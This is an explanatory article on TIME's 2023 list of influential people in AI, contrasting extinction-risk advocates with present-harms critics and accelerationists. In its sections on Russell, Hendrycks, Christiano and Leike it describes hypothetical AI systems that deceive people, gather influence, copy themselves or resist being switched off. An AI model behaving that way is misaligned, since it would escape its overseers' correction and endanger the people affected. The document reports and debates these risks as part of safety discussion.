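# The 2023 TIME100 AI list and the AI safety figures on it

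## What the list was and how TIME chose it

The TIME100 AI is a yearly list of the 100 people whom the American news magazine TIME considers most influential in artificial intelligence. TIME published the first edition on 7 September 2023, online and as an issue of the magazine with 28 of the 100 people on its cover. The list is an offshoot of the TIME 100, the magazine's general list of influential people, published every year since 2004. The first AI edition included the heads of the largest AI companies, researchers who warn that the technology could end humanity, and critics who think this warning misdirects attention. The rest were ministers, investors, artists and campaigners.

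TIME described the purpose of the list in two different ways. In *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI* (2023), editor in chief Sam Jacobs wrote that the hundred people amounted, more or less, to a map of the "relationships and power centers" behind AI. The press release (TIME, 2023) quoted TIME's chief executive, Jessica Sibley, on a mission to highlight people making the world better and more equitable. Only the first purpose requires including powerful people whether or not anyone admires them. The general TIME 100 has always had the same ambiguity. Most people treat a place on it as an honour, yet Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un were both on it in 2014. Jacobs's description is the safer guide to what an entry meant, because he wrote of rivals, regulators and people with flaws.

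### The argument about AI in 2023

The people on the list often used three terms. Extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI kills all or nearly all humans. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. The worry about extinction is usually that if companies build AGI, or a more capable system, before anyone has solved alignment, the system may pursue some other goal and people may be unable to stop it.

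Two public appeals brought this worry to a wider audience in the spring of 2023. The first was the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March and issued by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to human existence. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the newest model from the company OpenAI, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover every key developer. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit.

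The signatories said they wanted developers to step back from a race towards ever larger and less predictable models while other AI work continued. Their concerns went beyond extinction to include propaganda and lost jobs, and they objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". In its notes, the institute cited work by Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Dan Hendrycks, who warn of catastrophe, and a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues on the dangers of large language models. Bender and Gebru are among the best-known critics of talk about extinction. All five researchers named here were on TIME's list less than six months later.

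When Kahn (2023) covered the letter for Fortune on 29 March, it had more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI. The business names got the headlines, but The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio* also lists academic researchers, including Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. By September the number had passed 30,000, according to Russell's TIME100 AI profile, which CHAI, his research centre at Berkeley, quoted in *100 Most Influential People in AI* (2023). The institute's own counter later stood at 31,810.

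The second appeal, the *Statement on AI Risk*, came out on 30 May and is one sentence long. It opens "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco non-profit that organised it, explained on the statement's page that it wanted a short text to open up discussion and to make it common knowledge that a growing number of experts took the most severe risks seriously.

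The Statement made no demands, and signing it did not require anyone to stop training AI systems, which probably helps explain who was willing to sign. In *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) highlighted the chief executives of three leading laboratories (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic). It also named three Turing Award winners (Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Martin Hellman) and mentioned professors from Chinese universities and specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear technology. No leader from Meta signed. Seven of the fifteen signatories the centre singled out by name were on TIME's list in September.

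### TIME's year of AI covers

TIME had been reporting on all this as it happened, and Jacobs presents the list as the next step in that reporting. The sequence began in February, when TIME ran its first cover on generative AI, which produces text, images or video. The cover showed a dialogue with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. According to 80 Level's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Featured on TIME Magazine's Cover*, the reporters Andrew Chow and Billy Perrigo had asked the chatbot what it thought of their headline, "The AI Arms Race Is Changing Everything". In the story, they called the shift the most important technological breakthrough since social media.

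In March the magazine ran an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought a six-month pause was far too little. Jacobs accurately recalls that the essay prompted discussion of the Biden administration's AI plan in the White House briefing room, though the occasion was less solemn than that suggests. In Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*, correspondent Peter Doocy put Yudkowsky's prediction to the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, and asked whether she agreed that it "does not sound good". She laughed and told him that his delivery was quite something.

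TIME then published an issue in which several writers discussed the risks of AI. It went online days after the Statement on AI Risk, with a print date of 12 June. The cover line was "The End of Humanity: How Real is the Risk?", with the letters "a" and "i" glowing inside "humanity". Hendrycks (2023), who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in one contribution, *Survival of the Fittest*, that humanity was already on its way to giving up its dominance. TheWrap's *Time Cover on AI Declaring ‘End of Humanity’ Slammed as Fake News* collected replies from Twitter users who called the cover inaccurate and dangerous, complained of "tech doomers", or brought up TIME's old cover about the Y2K computer bug. These few replies are weak evidence of what readers in general thought, but they show that some people were accusing TIME of fearmongering three months before the list appeared.

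The coverage then moved away from extinction. In a June cover story announcing TIME's list of influential companies, Altman said he was very optimistic but ready for things to go "super wrong at any point". For the July cover story, Perrigo travelled to Karnataka, in southern India, to report on the workers who produce data for AI systems. He interviewed Manu Chopra, whose start-up Karya was testing a way for the rural poor to share in the proceeds of the AI boom. Jacobs also mentions charts by another reporter, Will Henshall, on how fast AI was improving. Jacobs writes that speed is the most important thing to understand about the technology, and quotes the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt making the same point.

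Yudkowsky, Hendrycks, Altman, Chopra and Schmidt all later appeared on the list. The same reporters, Chow and Perrigo, wrote or co-wrote ten of the 24 entries in its first category. Journalists who have spent months on a subject tend to think first of the people they met while covering it. The list therefore began from a particular body of reporting, which had already included cover stories on extinction risk and the treatment of data workers.

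### From hundreds of nominations to one hundred people

TIME began by gathering recommendations. Jacobs writes that editors and reporters took them from "dozens of sources" over several months, but he does not identify the sources. In its press release, TIME said it had approached industry leaders as well as dozens of expert sources, so some of the people suggesting names came from the industry the list covered. The general TIME 100 works in a similar way, with people from earlier lists sending in nominations.

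The recommendations produced hundreds of nominations, which TIME's staff narrowed to the final list. Jacobs mentions no outside jury or readers' vote, so the decision appears to have been entirely editorial. TIME's journalists also interviewed nearly everyone on the list, and Jacobs says the purpose was to learn how these people saw the path of AI. He does not say whether the interviews affected who was included.

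Naina Bajekal, an executive editor, led the work and gave three aims. TIME wanted to highlight the industry leaders at the front of the AI boom, people outside those companies who were grappling with ethical questions about how AI is used, and innovators around the world who were trying to apply AI to social problems. Safety research is not explicitly among these aims. An academic who warns of extinction fits the second if "ethical questions" is read broadly. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling AI systems smarter than people, fits none of them very well, yet TIME included him. The aims are best read as a rough statement of the balance the editors wanted.

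TIME did not publish much else about its method. Neither Jacobs's article nor the press release defines influence, lists criteria or gives anyone a score. TIME did not name its sources or the nominees it turned down, and it did not rank the hundred. The entries are not in alphabetical order, and the first category opens with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so a reader could easily mistake the order for a ranking. Outsiders can examine who got on the list but can only guess why, so anyone who says that TIME favoured one camp or snubbed a particular person is inferring it from the list itself.

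### The make-up of the hundred

TIME sorted the list into four categories. Three of the entries cover two people each, which is how 97 entries come to 100 people.

| Category | Entries | People | Shared entry | Others in the category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 24 | 25 | Dario and Daniela Amodei (Anthropic) | Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Jensen Huang |
| Innovators | 23 | 23 | none | Ted Chiang, Grimes, Manu Chopra |
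| Shapers | 26 | 27 | Romesh and Sunil Wadhwani (Wadhwani AI) | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Meredith Whittaker, Margrethe Vestager |
| Thinkers | 24 | 25 | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (Princeton) | Geoffrey Hinton, Timnit Gebru, Yann LeCun |

Not all copies of the list match this count. The Philippine Daily Tribune reprinted the names by category but has only 23 Leaders because it left out Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia. TIME's own page, *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2023* (2023), includes him and has 97 entries in total.

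The categories loosely follow people's positions. Leaders are nearly all executives and investors. Nine of the 23 Innovators are writers, musicians, artists or film-makers, and most of the others run young companies. Shapers include politicians, officials, campaigners and the policy staff of AI companies. Thinkers are mostly researchers at universities, non-profits or companies. The categories don't follow opinions about risk. Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed the Statement on AI Risk and are Leaders, Yudkowsky and Hendrycks are Shapers, and Hinton, Bengio and Russell are Thinkers, as are Bender and Gebru. The size of a category therefore doesn't show how many people TIME chose from each side of the argument. People from the same company also appear in different categories. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had five people on the list and Anthropic had three, spread over three categories.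 Together, the three laboratories account for 13 of the hundred.

TIME counted 43 chief executives, founders and co-founders on the list, and 41 women and nonbinary people. The first number is easy to misread as a count of businesspeople. TIME did not explain whom it included, but about 45 people on the list have "CEO", "founder" or "co-founder" in the job title that TIME printed, and several of them, such as Yudkowsky, Gebru and Tegmark, founded non-profits. The youngest person was Sneha Revanur, aged 18, who leads Encode Justice, a youth movement for ethical AI. TIME incorrectly listed the oldest as Hinton, aged 76, who had left Google that spring to speak about the dangers of the technology he helped to create. He was 75, and Anna Eshoo, a member of the US Congress and one of the Shapers, was 80.

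### Commercial ties

Jacobs disclosed that Marc and Lynne Benioff, TIME's owners and co-chairs, had invested in AI start-ups, and that Salesforce, the software company where Marc Benioff is chief executive, had also invested in AI companies. He added that TIME had disclosed these investments wherever they were relevant. Clara Shih, the chief executive of Salesforce AI, was on the list as a Leader.

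TIME also announced events to follow publication, with an emphasis on women in AI. The first was a series of talks at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference, in mid-September. The speakers included Alondra Nelson and Fei-Fei Li, who were both on the list. Meta was the presenting partner for a dinner in October, and Intel was to present talks on accessibility and responsible AI in November. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Sandra Rivera, who ran Intel's data centre and AI group, were also on the list.

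There is no evidence that TIME's owner or event sponsors influenced the choice of names. Meta, Intel and Salesforce were large enough in AI for their people to be plausible candidates anyway, and each company had one person on the list. Microsoft, which presented none of the announced events, had three.

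## The people who warned of catastrophe, and what they argued

The safety figures on the list agreed that advanced AI could kill everyone, but they disagreed about how likely this was and even more about what to do. Yudkowsky wanted governments to shut down the largest AI projects worldwide. Other researchers hoped to make the systems safe, or at least to put the companies under proper oversight. Altman, Hassabis and the Amodeis ran companies building the technology and accepted that the danger was real.

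### Yudkowsky's case for a shutdown

In its profile, TIME describes Yudkowsky as a decision theorist who did not attend high school or college and has warned for more than two decades that powerful AI will probably kill all of humanity. He founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000. In 2009 he started LessWrong, a community blog where he has published hundreds of articles about the dangers of AI. Most people outside that community first encountered his argument in the essay TIME published on 29 March 2023.

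Yudkowsky thinks the danger begins once AI is smarter than people. He writes that nobody can calculate in advance what happens at that point, and that a laboratory could pass it without noticing. Developers don't write the goals of a modern AI system by hand. They train the system, which produces a vast array of numbers that nobody knows how to read. An AI that cares about people is possible in principle, but nobody currently knows how to make one, so he expects the first superhuman system to have other goals.

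Yudkowsky argues that such a system could kill people without hating them, because it would have other uses for their atoms. He doesn't think people could stop it, and compares the contest to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, a program far stronger than any human player. He also thinks the AI would not stay confined to computers for long. Laboratories already make proteins to order from DNA sequences that customers email them, and a clever enough AI could use those laboratories to build artificial life.

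Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and trying again. Yudkowsky argues that a failure with AI would kill the people who were supposed to learn from it, so they would have to succeed on the first serious attempt. This is the most persuasive part of the essay. The weakest part is his confidence that everyone would die, which he calls "the obvious thing that would happen". If nobody understands these systems, it is hard to see how anyone can be so sure how they will turn out. He replies that very few possible goals leave room for human beings, and an AI whose goals nobody managed to choose will probably not have one of them, though the essay compresses this argument into a remark about the need for precision.

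For these reasons he refused to sign the pause letter, though he respected the signatories and thought a six-month pause was better than nothing. Researchers took more than 60 years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. He saw no plan for doing so that anyone could carry out in six months.

Yudkowsky proposed an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Countries would shut down the big clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, and lower the cap as training methods became more efficient. He considered an exemption for AI that works only on biology, but said he would drop it if it complicated matters at all.

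### The airstrike passage

A moratorium like this fails if one country ignores it, and the essay's most notorious passage is about that case. Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that diplomats should rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of such an exchange to make large training runs less likely.

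At the White House, Doocy asked about the prediction that everyone would die. Many critics online focused instead on Yudkowsky's remarks about airstrikes. Some accused him of calling for violence, and some said he wanted nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign.

Yudkowsky answered both charges in notes dated 30 and 31 March, which appear in the version of his TIME essay reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that every law ultimately rests on force, and that he had been frank about this so that honest opponents could argue that the treaty was not worth it. He distinguished lawful force by states from unlawful force by individuals, which he did not endorse. He also supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He meant that the allies should bomb the data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He wanted them to announce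 this well in advance because, he argued, vagueness about such things had helped to start both world wars.

Yudkowsky conceded that attacking a country that had not signed the treaty would be extraordinary, since most treaties bind only their signatories. His precedent was Israel's 1981 strike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, so the precedent does not help much with the case of a nuclear-armed country. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

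These notes adequately answer the charge that Yudkowsky was inciting violence, but they are less convincing to a reader who doubts his estimate of the risk. Risking nuclear war may be reasonable if the alternative is almost certain extinction, but it looks reckless if the chance of extinction is, say, 10 percent and there may be other ways to reduce it. The proposal depends on his near-certainty, which most of the other safety figures did not share.

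### Researchers and advocates with other remedies

Paul Christiano worked on making AI follow human wishes and on testing whether it could do harm. He was the lead author of the 2017 paper *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which showed how to train a system by having people compare pairs of its outputs and rewarding it for the kind they prefer. Three of his co-authors, Jan Leike, Shane Legg and Dario Amodei, were also on TIME's list. The method later helped turn raw language models into usable products such as ChatGPT, an awkward example of safety research that also served the race to build more powerful AI. Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose staff tested GPT-4 before its release and found it ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources without help.

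Leike wanted to use AI to align AI. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to the "superalignment" team that he led with Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. In an interview with 80,000 Hours a few weeks later, he argued that for many tasks, including alignment research, judging work is easier than producing it, so people could hand much of the research to AI systems and check the results. Yudkowsky had already written in his essay that hearing of this plan should make any sensible person panic. The two men disagree about whether people can check the work of a machine that may be smarter than them and may try to mislead them. Leike's principle is plausible for a mathematical proof, but less obviously true for a claim that a system will stay harmless once nobody can switch it off.

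Russell blames the standard way of designing AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. People are bad at stating objectives completely, so he proposes machines that are uncertain about what people want. A machine that is sure of its objective has a reason to resist being switched off, whereas an uncertain one can take the attempt as evidence that it has misunderstood. Testifying to the US Senate in July 2023, he described the problem as how to "maintain power, forever" over entities more powerful than ourselves (CHAI, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, 2023). He was nonetheless more hopeful than Yudkowsky. According to his TIME profile, as quoted by CHAI, he felt more optimistic than he had ten years earlier because governments had become willing to listen.

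Dan Hendrycks worried more about competition than about a single machine with the wrong goal. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argued that companies and armies will keep whichever AI systems help them win, and that these will likely include systems that deceive people and gather influence, even if nobody intends this. Competition also means that a technical solution to alignment might not be enough, since a developer in a hurry could leave it out.

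In his TIME profile, Hendrycks called competitive pressures "the largest risk factor" and thought the worst competition would be between armies. He estimated that an international AI arms race, once begun, would have an 80 percent chance of ending in a catastrophe that could kill all or most of humanity. Hendrycks had just become safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's new AI company, although the newsletter he edits had warned that the company would intensify the race. He expected xAI to become a leading developer whatever he did, and preferred to advise it. He took a salary of one dollar a year and no shares.

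Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, thought AI companies were trapped in competition and would have to stop together. His institute, which TIME describes as concerned with "extreme large-scale risks", issued the pause letter for this reason, but no company paused. In The Decoder's article "MIT professor behind famous 'AI pause letter' still thinks a pause is needed", Tegmark calls the competition "a race to the bottom" but counts the letter as a success because it made worrying about AI respectable.

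Jess Whittlestone was the safety figure closest to the critics. She ran AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and wanted to take extreme risks seriously without depending on the industry for a job. She told TIME that she was sceptical of companies' claims that great benefits would come soon, and that governments needed something firmer than "pinky promises". She argued that oversight of technology companies would help with racial bias now and with more powerful systems later. By September 2023 she was almost worried that attention to extreme risks had gone too far, at the expense of inequality, disinformation and concentrated power.

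### Two scientists who changed their minds

Yudkowsky had been saying much the same thing for twenty years, which made him easy to ignore. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were harder to dismiss because they had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, the technique behind modern AI, and their warnings cast doubt on the value of their own work.

Hinton had always assumed that the brain was better than the machines he built to imitate it. TIME (2023) reports that he had a "slow eureka moment" in February 2023, when he realised that digital intelligence might already be the better kind and only needed to grow. At the growth rate of the time, AI systems could have 100 trillion connections within five years, about as many as there are between neurons in the brain. Hinton has also pointed out that many copies of one digital model can learn different things and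 share them at once, which brains cannot do. He said that anyone who wanted to know how it felt to live under something smarter should "ask a chicken".

His argument gives a reason to expect machines that outthink people, but it does much less to explain why they would want to take over. Counting connections is also a loose comparison, since nobody knows how many connections in an AI system equal one in a brain.

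Bengio changed his mind mainly about timing, because of ChatGPT and GPT-4. He told the Senate hearing where Russell also testified that researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but that it now seemed possible within a few years or decades. He could no longer leave the danger to later generations, and nobody was ready for it. Unlike Hinton, he signed the pause letter.

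### The laboratory leaders who built it anyway

Several of the people developing the most powerful systems had worried about them for years. According to NonZero Newsletter, Altman wrote about the threat of superhuman machines in 2015, ten months before OpenAI existed and before he had any obvious reason to fake concern. In 2011 Shane Legg, who had founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman the year before, called AI his number one risk for the century. Sutskever told Technology Review, as quoted in Fortune (2023), that it was obviously important that no superintelligence "go rogue". The age of some of these statements counts against dismissing them as marketing.

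The usual argument for building AGI despite the danger is that somebody will build it whatever any one company does, so it is better for cautious people to reach it first than careless ones. Anthropic adds that researchers need access to the strongest models to study how they go wrong. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI to found the company in 2021, and TIME (2023) credits it with pioneering work on looking inside AI systems, something like a brain scan, and with a new alignment method. Dario Amodei also hoped that Anthropic's existence would lead other companies "to become more like us", which he called part of its theory of change.

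Some evidence supports that hope. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied its safety measures to how dangerous its models became, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within nine months.

The counterargument is that every careful new company is also another competitor. Altman and Musk helped start OpenAI partly because they did not trust Google, DeepMind's owner, with AGI. The Amodeis then left OpenAI with a different vision of safety, and Musk founded xAI two years later. Together, they turned one leading laboratory into four. Even Yudkowsky played a part. Altman wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI and had helped DeepMind get funding.

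The race also changed how the cautious companies behaved. In January 2023 Hassabis advised against moving fast and breaking things. In February Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". Yudkowsky quoted the boast in his essay as proof of how unserious the industry was. By April Google had merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory to speed up its work. Yudkowsky thought many researchers privately expected a catastrophe and kept going because others would continue without them. The laboratory leaders gave the same reason for continuing, and he considered it a reason for the rest of the world to step in.

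Neither side can show what would have happened without the careful companies. The leaders' case is strongest if AGI was inevitable, but their judgment of that is unreliable because their own work helps make it look inevitable.

### What they have done since

The dispute reached OpenAI's board within three months of the list. In November 2023 the directors, including Sutskever, dismissed Altman, but he returned within days. TIME (2023) named him CEO of the Year in December. Sutskever left in May 2024, saying he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI safely. Leike resigned days later and, in posts that Fortune (2024) quotes, said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its priorities and had reached "a breaking point".

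Leike also complained that safety had come second to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. OpenAI disbanded the team. According to TIME's *Jan Leike*, Altman said that August that OpenAI would give at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. This was looser than its July 2023 promise, which covered only superintelligence alignment. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he continued to work on ways for people to supervise AI on tasks too complex for them to judge unaided.

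Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. The company says it will release no product until it has built a safe superintelligence. One of his co-founders, Daniel Gross, an investor whom TIME had listed among its Leaders, left for Meta in 2025, and Sutskever became chief executive. Sutskever is another worried researcher who started a new laboratory, although the company's promise to stay out of the product market is an attempt to avoid part of the race.

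Christiano joined the US government as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, where, according to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, his job was to design and run tests of the most advanced models. According to a later biography, MATS's *Paul Christiano*, he runs the Alignment Research Center and advises the institute's successor. Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2024 for his work on neural networks, and Fortune (2024) covered the award by quoting his earlier remark that he could not see "a path that guarantees safety". Hassabis shared the chemistry prize the same week. Bengio started LawZero in 2025, a non-profit that is trying to build AI with no goals of its own.

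In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which makes the argument of the TIME essay at greater length and again calls for an international halt. The publisher's biography of Yudkowsky mentions his place on TIME's list.

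## The people who thought the warnings misdirected, and whether TIME took a side

Yudkowsky and the other safety figures shared the list with people who thought the safety warnings drew attention to the wrong problems. The present-harms critics believed AI companies were already hurting people, and wanted governments and workers to restrain the companies. Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Marc Andreessen also distrusted talk of extinction, but worried it would slow a technology they thought the world needed.

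### Harms that had already happened

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's AI ethics team together until they wrote a paper on large language models with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. According to TIME's *Timnit Gebru* (2023), they argued that bias in these models followed from a choice to put speed ahead of safety. Gebru refused to take her name off the paper and lost her job in 2020. She says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. Mitchell lost her job too, and Google told TIME that she had broken its code of conduct. Gebru then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, where she could do this kind of research outside a large technology company.

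Bender doubts that language models understand anything. In a 2020 paper, as TIME retells it, she and a co-author imagined an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two desert islands. After listening to the islanders, the octopus can predict their replies so well that it cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. When a bear attacks the other islander, who asks for help, the octopus can't help because it never knew what the words meant. Bender sees "danger inherent in people thinking it understands". She also complains that language models use a lot of energy, repeat biases and state falsehoods with confidence, and that they often work much worse in languages other than English, which matters if an emergency service relies on one.

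Bender also told TIME that anyone who expects a system to learn things outside its training data is "expecting magic". That part of her argument has held up poorly, because language models have become much more capable since 2023 than the octopus story suggests. Her practical complaints hold up better. A capable model can still repeat a prejudice, and it may do more damage than a poor one because people trust it more.

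Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, was more concerned with who owns AI. While she worked at Google, someone asked her to fund a system for predicting genocides, and she wondered how it would define genocide. She came to think that AI depended on data and computing power that only the richest technology companies had, and that they had got these through surveillance. She told TIME that "the Venn diagram of privacy concerns and AI concerns is a circle". Her remedies, according to Context, were privacy law and labour organising. She also warned that the industry had too much influence over attempts to regulate it.

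Mitchell was glad that companies had begun to promise AI aligned with human values, but she thought they treated values as an oversimplified mathematical problem, in a culture that excluded too many women and people of colour. This is a fair challenge to alignment researchers such as Leike and Christiano, because a method that makes an AI do what its users want doesn't settle what should happen when users, or the people they affect, want different things. Alignment still needs to be solved, though, because a system that nobody can control doesn't serve anyone's values.

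Several of the critics check whether AI products do what their makers claim. Abeba Birhane audits AI models and the large datasets used to train them, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Professor Abeba Birhane named to TIME’s inaugural TIME100 AI list* (2023). Deborah Raji, a fellow at the Mozilla Foundation, helped expose racial and gender bias in commercial face recognition. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton wrote the newsletter AI Snake Oil, which had 13,000 readers when TIME chose them, as Rouse reported for their research centre. They questioned bad news about AI as well as good. When a study seemed to show that ChatGPT was becoming less capable, they urged caution, according to Matsakis (2023), in *The Princeton researchers calling out ‘AI snake oil’*. Their book of the same name came out in 2024.

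Bender remained just as critical, telling Gulan Media (2026) that "AI" isn't one thing, so it makes no sense to regulate it. She wanted regulators to watch the people and organisations that build these systems, and to strengthen rights to privacy, environmental protection and worker organising. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, an American health charity, supported Gebru's institute. It wrote in *How a Black Woman is Making AI a Force for Equity* (2025) that racism and bias are embedded in the algorithms behind AI.

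### The distraction claim

Many of the critics went further and argued that warnings about extinction take attention away from harms like these. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) traces this worry to a 2016 Nature article by Ryan Calo and Kate Crawford, who was also on TIME's list. In June 2023 Nature's editors told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee later agreed that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, though it would not rule out a catastrophe.

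Whittaker also made a point about whose fears count, which the blogger Belshaw, in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, summarises as a mismatch between the harm marginalised people suffer now and the harm very powerful people might suffer later. Extinction would kill marginalised people too, but her point explains why a technology executive's warning might sound hollow to someone who has already lost a job because of a faulty algorithm.

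The critics also suspected that talk of doom helps the companies that sell AI. A chief executive who warns that a product could end the world is also telling investors that it is powerful. Hoes and Gilardi cite a 2023 essay by Bender and Alex Hanna for the view that such talk suits technology companies. Mitchell told TIME that "learn" means different things for machines and people, and that she thought people were exploiting the ambiguity to mislead the public.

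*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) explains the investment boom more simply, arguing that ChatGPT attracted the money and the fear came afterwards. It also points out that companies worry a good deal about immediate harms because these damage their brands. It concedes that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could well distract from present harms. The suspicion therefore fits some company leaders better than Yudkowsky, whose proposal would have shut down their largest projects.

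### The people who feared slowing down

LeCun, who worked at Meta in 2023, thought his fellow Turing Award winners Hinton and Bengio were wrong. In TIME's *Yann LeCun* he argued that intelligence and the wish to dominate are unrelated. He said people want to dominate because they evolved as a social species with hierarchies. Orangutans are clever and have no such desire, and he thought a machine could be the same.

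This answers Hinton better than it answers Russell. In Russell's argument, a machine doesn't need to want power, because any fixed objective gives it a reason to stop people switching it off. Orangutans are also a poor example, because people have pushed them towards extinction mainly by clearing forests for other purposes, without any wish to dominate them.

LeCun's second argument was that developers would make AI safe the way engineers made airliners safe, through decades of careful refinement. Nobody in 1960, he argued, would have put a thousand people on an untested transatlantic jet. TIME's editors added a note that this process had killed thousands of passengers. Yudkowsky would object that humanity survives plane crashes and learns from them. The disagreement is about whether a dangerous AI would fail in small ways first. LeCun thought it would, and he proposed to hard-wire objectives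 that the system could not violate. He compared designing these objectives to writing laws, but that comparison is not very reassuring because people break laws and find gaps in them.

LeCun was most persuasive when he said that the AI of 2023 posed no existential risk. He defended Meta's decision to give its models away by noting that earlier open models had not led to a flood of disinformation, cyberattacks or engineered diseases, though that is weaker evidence about more capable models. He admitted that working at Meta coloured his opinion to some extent, but he was quick to question other people's motives. According to ITPro's *Who is Yann LeCun?*, he called existential warnings fear-mongering in the service of "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Whittaker also feared that companies would write their own rules, but she therefore wanted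 stronger regulation.

LeCun has since left Meta. His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, had raised $1.03 billion by March 2026, according to TIME's *Yann LeCun* (2026). He still thinks large language models are a dead end and wants to train AI to understand the physical world instead. If he is right, warnings based on the progress of language models are premature. That progress has made his position harder to defend, but it does not affect his argument about motives.

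Andrew Ng, founder of the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, made this side's best-known joke in 2015, when he compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison works only if dangerous AI is very far away, and Bengio had changed his mind about that.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, published the essay "Why AI Will Save the World" in June 2023. He dismissed the idea that AI might decide to kill people as a category error, because a machine is not alive and has no motives. Like LeCun's orangutan argument, this overlooks the possibility that a machine could do great damage without anything like human motives. His argument about the benefits a slowdown might forgo was stronger. Fortune (2023) reported that he expected AI to help solve the climate crisis, reduce deaths in war and raise productivity, and that he rejected the idea that there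 is only a fixed amount of work for people to do. If even part of this is right, Yudkowsky's indefinite moratorium would sacrifice a great deal, much more than a six-month pause would.

Andreessen also had money at stake. His firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least ten more in 2023, according to TIME, and he campaigned against regulation that might constrain them. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that by December 2025 his side was winning in Washington, where President Trump had adopted policies friendly to the industry.

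### Testing the distraction claim

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether stories about extinction make people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate risks or benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the headlines would differ only in subject.

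Participants in the first and third experiments rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third, they rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about anything else. In the second experiment, readers of these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the distraction claim predicts, but the result just missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for multiple tests (adjusted p = 0.051). The larger third experiment did not reproduce the drop. Its participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

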